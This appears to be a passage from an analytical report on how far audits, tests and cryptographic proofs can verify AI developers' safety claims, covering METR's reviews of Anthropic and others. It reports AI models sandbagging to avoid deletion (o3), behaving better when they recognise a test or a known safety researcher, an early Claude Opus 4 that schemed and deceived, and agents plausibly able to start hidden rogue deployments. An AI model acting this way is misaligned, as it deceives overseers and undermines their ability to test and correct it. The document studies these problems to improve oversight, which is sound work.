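A reader who saw all three reports would be justified in a belief of 0.87 if all were favourable, but only about 0.015 if two were unfavourable. Hiding two unfavourable reports therefore greatly changes the belief a reader can justify, even when the reader suspects that they exist.

The numbers are the same even if the developer never planned to deceive anyone. It might respond to each unfavourable report by finding fault with the auditor and hiring another, until it gets a report it considers fair. Stricter audits remain stronger evidence, but repeated attempts weaken them too. With three attempts allowed, the ratio for the sound audit drops from 18 to 7.

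However, a developer's power to suppress an unfavourable report does not by itself weaken a favourable one. If there is only one audit, a favourable report appears whenever the auditor reaches a favourable conclusion, so its likelihood ratio is the same whether or not the developer would have suppressed an unfavourable one. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review of its section on misalignment, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. The unused veto therefore does not weaken any findings in Anthropic's favour, unless Anthropic had silenced other reviewers of the same section or these reviewers had softened their judgments in advance.

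A developer can also choose which results to include in a report. Milgrom modelled a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer announces a model with five impressive safety scores, readers who know that the developer ran fifty tests should assume that the other forty-five scores are no better than the worst of the five.

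Even when every audit is published, several may share a weakness. If two sound audits had independent errors, their combined ratio would be 18 × 18 = 324, and two favourable reports would raise the doubter's belief to 0.99. But suppose an audit passes five in every hundred false claims, four because the developer's records lack the incriminating material and one because of the auditor's own mistakes. Every auditor who relies on those records will pass the same four. No number of favourable reports can then raise the combined ratio above 1/0.04, or 25. The second report raises it only from 18 to about 20, and the doubter's belief from 0.82 to 0.83.

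Anthropic's first count of its incidents missed a fourth one because that incident's transcripts were not among the test runs the company searched in July. Ten outside auditors rereading the same runs would have missed it too. Auditors who share methods, such as using the same AI model to read transcripts, will also tend to miss the same things. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from separate sources, as it would if Hugging Face's logs of the break-in matched OpenAI's.

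### When silence is evidence

If developers tend to publish good results, readers might reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) illustrated this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the exact number.

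Economists call this result unravelling. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality. Buyers then underrate the next best products unless their sellers disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Grossman showed that this holds even for a single seller with no competitors. Milgrom reached the same conclusion without relying on any particular product. If buyers suspect the worst of whatever a salesman withholds, he can do no better than to disclose everything.

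Both models depend on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and that buyers can check what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor could explain his contribution to ulcer research, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. Most of the evidence for an AI developer's safety claims is closer to the ulcer research, because it is hard to check without training.

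Disclosure has drawbacks for AI developers too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. These are believable reasons for an honest developer to withhold information, but a developer with something to hide could also give them.

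Grossman suggested that when buyers can't verify quality, a seller can offer a guarantee against a failure they will notice, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then take an incomplete guarantee as a sign of poor quality. That might work for an AI service that often goes offline, but not for a company that secretly keeps users' conversations, because the users would never find out.

For AI audits, the most doubtful assumption is that readers know there is something to disclose. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information, and left the other case to later work. Suppose everyone knows that an auditor has checked a developer's deletion claim by the sound method, and that the developer would publish a favourable report. If no report appears, the doubter should infer that the result was bad and lower their belief in the claim from 0.2 to about 0.03.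 But if the doubter thinks there was only a 10 per cent chance of any audit, the missing report should lower their belief only to about 0.19.

Outsiders often cannot know whether a developer has had an audit that went badly. In a post about its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) explained that when it works on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is working with, and they use a codename. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, and METR might get no early access without it. But it also means that an assessment could begin, go badly and end without the public hearing of it. The economists Farhi, Lerner and Tirole noted in *Fear of Rejection?* that research on certifiers had paid little attention to whether applications for certification are public. For a doubter, whether applications are public can matter as much as the quality of the tests.

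Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier with no competitors profits most by announcing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Suppose products are equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier approves everything except the very worst, an approved product is worth £50 on average, so the certifier can charge nearly £50 for approval. Even the maker of a £100 product will pay, because it can't sell the product without approval. Since almost every product ends up certified, buyers learn almost nothing from a certificate.

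But competition may lead certifiers to reveal everything, according to Lizzeri. The maker of the £100 product would presumably prefer a certifier that published its true value. AI developers have few auditors to choose from, but Lizzeri's explanation doesn't fit METR well, because METR is funded by donations and isn't trying to maximise its income from fees. METR has a different reason to be discreet, which is that developers can refuse to give it access.

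Audits that withhold detailed results can inform the public about developers that would otherwise refuse to be audited. A developer that expects a mediocre result may refuse an audit that would publish its exact scores beside its rivals', yet accept one that gives only a broad conclusion. The paper *Coarse Grades* draws a parallel with household appliances in the United States, where the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures.

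### METR's pilot risk report

METR had to make this trade in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for the public.

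The pilot was about "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months as models improved.

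The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But in a footnote METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it listed the concessions it had made:

- Any company could leave without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
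- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

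METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader who commented on METR's summary put it more bluntly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This dependence influenced the design of the pilot, including the offer of a silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to resist. The process had no established template and relied on volunteers. METR stood by its conclusions and wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

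These concessions limit what the report can show in different ways. Letting companies leave silently doesn't weaken METR's findings about the four that stayed, but it makes the report weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. A fifth company could have joined, apparently even read its confidential report, and left. Other developers' absence from the report is therefore no evidence about them, since they may have left, refused to join, or never been asked.

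If METR's description of the withheld claims is accurate, they had little to do with its main conclusions, and a reader should raise c only slightly for those conclusions. But the reader has to take METR's word for what was relevant. The footnote counts in METR's favour, since an auditor willing to approve anything would have little reason to publish a list of its own compromises.

Possible pressure from the companies is a reason to doubt only one half of METR's conclusion. It would have pushed METR towards reassurance, so it doesn't weaken the finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. But a friendly auditor might have said anyway that such deployments would not have been robust, so 1/c limits how much that finding should change a doubter's mind.

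METR may well have been right to accept the terms, because without them there might have been no report, but that doesn't make the report stronger evidence. The terms have since improved, at least at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the arrangement announced in October gives the company no veto over what METR publishes. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

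*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors working inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed timetable would make the absence of a report much more informative, because readers would know that one was due and could ask why it hadn't appeared.

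## What testing a model can show

How likely an auditor is to catch a false claim about a model's behavior depends largely on what tests they can run and whether they test the same model that people use.

### Black-box and white-box tests

In a black-box test, the tester sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs, much as a customer would. In a white-box test, the tester can also examine the model's internals, which may include its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary of this text, so auditors usually need permission to read the original.

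In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a case where this access mattered. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 some chemistry questions, along with a hidden note warning that any model with a high score would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was poor at chemistry.

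A black-box test can prove that a model can do something, or that it sometimes fails, because the output is the proof. It is much less useful for explaining the result. With white-box access, a tester can look for the cause and run experiments, such as editing the model's reasoning partway through to see whether its behaviour changes. But white-box results need more interpretation. A detector that reads activations may respond to something other than what its designers intended, and one that finds nothing may have missed something.

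### Proving an ability and ruling one out

Success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Failure doesn't set an upper bound, because a better method might have succeeded. In one set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

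Repeating a test many times may not reveal an ability that a different test would draw out. A claim that a model can't do something is therefore only as reliable as the testers' efforts to get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse by people if they were better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, for example by working with a version that has had no safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no similar way to rule out harm from a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that its testers never found.

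Failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model can be strong evidence that others would fail too. If a skilled team with extra access spends months trying to get help with a weapon and fails, that is a good reason to think an amateur with a chatbot would also fail. It is a much weaker reason to think a government laboratory would.

### The rule of three

Other claims concern how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails on any given query with probability p, and a tester tries n queries. If the queries are independent, then:

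P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, by the statistical rule of three. A model that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

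If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that bound still allows up to a million failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

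Suppose a developer claims that its model fails less than once in a million queries, but the real rate is ten times that. The model would pass 3,000 tests without a failure about 97 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore about 1.03, so it should barely change anyone's confidence in the claim.

Testers who are worried about rare behaviour usually construct situations that seem likely to provoke it, rather than relying on random queries. If the behaviour still doesn't appear, that can be more reassuring than the rule of three implies, but nobody can calculate how much more, because the tests are no longer a random sample.

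### Tests that don't resemble real use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate in real use only if the test queries are a random sample of real queries, which they seldom are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied whether models admit to being AI, using questions that people had written. When it was unclear whether they were dealing with a machine, only 31 per cent of people asked directly, and their questions were far more varied than the ones machines generate for tests. Across 17 text models, disclosure rates for direct questions ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. The wording of the question explained 26–37 per cent of the variation in responses, and the choice of model only 10–18 per cent.

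A developer could truthfully report that its model nearly always admits to being an AI in tests, even if users who phrase the question differently often get another answer. Results from near-identical tests also shouldn't be treated as independent, because 3,000 variations on one question provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than 3,000.

Developers can weaken their own tests by using them to guide training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests, the released model is bound to pass them, and the result gives little indication of how the model will behave in other situations. An outside auditor can help by using tests the developer has never seen.

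### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected during a test of whether it would pander to users' political views, saying it would prefer it "if we were just honest about what's happening". The testers conceded that this test was "somewhat clumsy", but models also recognise less obvious ones. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

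According to O'Brien, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so a tester who relied on such disclosures would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognised a test.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. A model with bad tendencies might hide them when it recognises a test, making a clean result likely whether or not the claim of safety is true. Suppose such a model recognises four tests in five and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 600 then provide any evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If all the tests share a telltale feature, the model might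 recognise all of them, and the clean result would then provide no evidence of safety.

Real models don't seem to hide all their misbehaviour when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Awareness of the test therefore made o3 look better than it was, but did not hide the problem. An auditor who ignored this effect would have underestimated the rate by nearly half.

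Developers can't dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model recognised the test. The behaviour still shows that the model can act that way, though it may have done so only because it took the situation for a game.

### Models that recognise the user

A model may also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the AI research group Transluce published a study of this. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, used Claude Code, a programming tool that passes the user's email address to the model. They gave Claude 280 user identities, in four groups of 70:

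- well-known people in AI, chosen with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI;
- invented members of the general American public.

Each identity came with an email address and a short note giving the person's name and job. Claude then did four tasks where the user's identity was irrelevant. It chose an action in a moral dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded another response out of ten, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Claude got the same items under every identity, about 100 per task, so differences beyond random noise had to come from the identity.

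The average effects were small. When answering well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the exam questions, than when answering members of the public. Its grades were 0.11 points lower, and it more often reasoned before answering. The researchers found no average difference in how often it refused borderline requests outright.

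The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but accounted for eight of the ten largest overall shifts.

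Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's name on 24 models from several companies. With the name, 22 of them stated lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning: GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 per cent but still changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning the user in 63 per cent.

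The study probably overstates how much identity matters in general. The researchers piloted more tasks and scaled up those that showed an effect. The dropped tasks, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model cheating, tended to have more objective answers. The study also mostly measured models' self-reports and how they graded text, not their conduct in important work.

Even so, the finding is awkward for auditors, because the kind of people who carry out audits get the most unusual treatment. A safety researcher testing a model under her own name may find it slightly more cautious than the public does. She can't simply correct for this, since the effects differ from person to person and sometimes make the model less cautious. Using invented names isn't enough either, because it could miss behaviour that only real and powerful people would trigger.

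### What to do about it

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe models at moments when they don't suspect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that sampling ordinary interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

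Chiodo's approach has a statistical advantage because it uses a random sample of actual conversations, which the rule of three requires. These conversations also contain no test for the model to recognise. But the approach can only begin once people are using the model, and it requires giving auditors access to private conversations. It is also unsuitable for learning about failures that would be unacceptable even once. Steinhardt is right about prediction, but he doesn't offer a full alternative. He says, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." His team had partial success with more precise instructions. Telling a model to be objective only narrowed the gap in its grades, but three of four detailed marking schemes closed it.

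In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI argued that auditors should get a model's full written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further. Some developers can suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, so that a model responds as if the test were real. Apollo thinks outside auditors should be able to use a model altered in this way whenever the developer's own staff do.

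The case for reading activations rests mainly on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8 per cent of cases, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, but detectors trained on its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the models look somewhat better than they were, although interfering with activations might itself cause misbehaviour.

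Apollo has an interest in this argument because its business is testing models and it would gain from better access. But an outsider limited to black-box tests could not have run any of these experiments. Apollo's stronger claim, that testers must assume awareness "materially affects" every black-box result, seems right when a model passes a safety test. It doesn't hold when a model breaks into a server, because the model can do so whether or not it knew it was being tested.

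### Whether users get the tested model

Testing doesn't help users if the auditor tested a different model from the one they use. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later ranked around 32nd.

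The experimental model did come second, and nobody had faked a vote, but anyone who took the ranking as evidence about the downloadable model was badly misled.

A month later, an unfavourable result raised the same difficulty. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model, explaining that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had largely fixed this fault before release. That may well be true, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding. But Apollo had judged a version the public would never use, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that the fault was largely fixed in the released model.

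Even after release, users can't easily tell which model is answering them. A company that sells access to a model could save money by using a smaller one or a compressed copy with less precise weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' answers from those of compressed copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model what it is didn't help much, because models have little information about their own size or compression.

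Newer methods are better at detecting when a service has substituted a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test that uses only the text of the answers. Across 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a service secretly answered 10 per cent of requests with a cheaper model, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In those settings, an alarm makes the odds of substitution at least ten times higher. A clean result reduces the odds to about a third of what they were, which is useful evidence but far from proof that no substitution occurred.

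### Secure hardware

A stronger approach ties the test result and the user's answer to the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) does this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can sign a statement of exactly what software is running inside that environment. The system also uses hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. A hash serves as a file's fingerprint because changing the file in any way changes the hash.

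An audit then works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of both, which the developer and the auditor check.
2. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted test questions and scoring program. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The environment runs the test. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
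4. When a user later sends a question, a sealed environment loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the one in the log, and returns the answer. A further signed statement links the question, the answer, the model and the audit score.

A developer in Meta's position could not pass off one model's score as another's under this system, because the hashes would differ. The auditor can also keep its questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them.

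The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost, but the largest models need many GPUs working together, which the secure hardware they considered did not support.

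To get around the limits on model size, the auditor can test a compressed copy while the developer serves the original, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the original. This proves where the copy came from, but not that the two models behave alike. If they don't, the audit results may not apply to the model people actually use, which was also the problem for those who relied on Llama's ranking.

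Users must also trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this includes trusting the maker's secret keys and its defences against attacks that extract information from the chip. For most people, Amazon is probably a more independent source than an AI developer vouching for itself. It is less independent when the developer is Anthropic, because Amazon is a major investor in the company.

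### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with outside academics. It lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check which model they are talking to.

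*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. First, the developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the developer to one exact set of weights. Creating the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and it can then be used for about 16 million requests. For each request, the developer produces a proof that the committed model gave the answer.

To make the proof, the developer records every step of the model's calculation and encodes the record so that a mistake anywhere would spread through much of it. The developer then takes another fingerprint, this time of the encoded record, and that fingerprint determines which parts the checker examines. The developer therefore can't choose which parts are examined or change the record afterwards. A false calculation has a negligible chance of passing, even though the checker looks at a small fraction of the record and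 never sees the weights.

Proofs of a model's computation are much easier to check than to produce. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing it takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A company is therefore unlikely to prove every conversation, but it could prove a random sample or the answers that somebody disputes.

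The proof also covers less than a user might assume. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one, the model's top choice for the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that this choice was fair. If a company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shortened reply.

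Song raises a more basic objection. Proofs of this kind need exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies run their models with faster, approximate arithmetic. FlashProve therefore proves what a whole-number version of the model would do. Solberg reports that this version's top choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. An honest company could therefore be unable to prove an answer its real model gave. It could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, but would then have to show that this version was as good and as safe as the original.

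The rival systems from Solberg and Song have their own drawbacks. Solberg's proves the whole reply, including the random choices, at about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but it would gradually leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Song's checks random samples of the calculation as the company actually ran it, but with the default settings a company could get nearly half of the work wrong and still pass.

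Pogorelec reports that Anthropic cautions that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked mathematics and running code may not match exactly. Someone has to compare them by hand, so users who rely on the proof still depend on experts, though any competent expert can make the comparison without the developer's permission. Anthropic tested the system on the public version of Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude.

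A commitment identifies a model only by its fingerprint, so it helps readers of an audit only if the auditor confirms that it tested the model with that fingerprint. Even then, the proof doesn't cover safeguards that run outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or show what the company does with the conversation afterwards. A model that recognises tests can also behave well for the auditor and badly for the user, even though its weights are the same.

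## What inspection inside a company can show, and how much the public sees

Users can learn something about a model from tests and cryptographic proofs, but very little about how its maker behaves. If OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, or Anthropic states that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research, nobody can check the claim by questioning a chatbot. An auditor has to go inside the company and examine what its staff write and say and what its computers record.

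Documents show what a company decided and when. A dated release checklist can show whether someone approved a model before the last safety test had finished. But people write many documents knowing that outsiders may read them, and a written policy may describe a procedure that nobody follows. Interviews are better at revealing unused procedures, because an engineer may mention in passing that the team always fills in the checklist a week later. Staff can be mistaken, though, or worried about their jobs. Internal data such as logs and test scores are harder to distort, but someone has to interpret them, and the company usually decides which of them the auditor gets.

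Inspection inside a company can catch errors as simple as a miscount. Anthropic's February 2026 case that automated research posed very little risk relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

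### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits largely by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. The cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
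| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; policies ignored in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
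| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few developers closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of that year. They thought the two higher levels might become practical during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

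An AAL-1 audit is of little use for checking claims about conduct, because the auditor largely takes the company's policies, and its written assurances that staff follow them, at face value. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, it could use the records of one release to confirm that the company followed its own rules. But it looks only at samples, and it assumes that they are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. A reader who suspects the company of lying needs an audit at AAL-3 or above.

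### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If the effect is large, each model helps to build the next one sooner, leaving less time to notice and fix problems.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI.

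METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR was very uncertain about the estimate. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. After October 2025 this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

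Including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the released models' scores alone could reasonably be read as a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. Adding the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

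METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

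METR's review was close to an AAL-2 audit in length and access. However, an AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, while METR worked from Anthropic's records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had got the unreleased models' scores wrong.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so its silence on the subject does not mean it had found anything bad. But Anthropic presumably had some idea of what the figures would show, and if they were favorable, it would have had a reason to let the check go ahead. Readers know about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it.

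The cancelled check supports an objection that Gyges (2026) raised in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators (outside auditors who work within the company for weeks or months) and had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a real difference, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But Gyges also concluded that METR is not a meaningful check, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found about one of Anthropic's public statements.

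### A speed-up of 1.97

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article for investors.

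METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

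The public statement was not false, since Anthropic's best guess was below two and the company leaned towards a lower number. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader told only that the factor was "not yet" two might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

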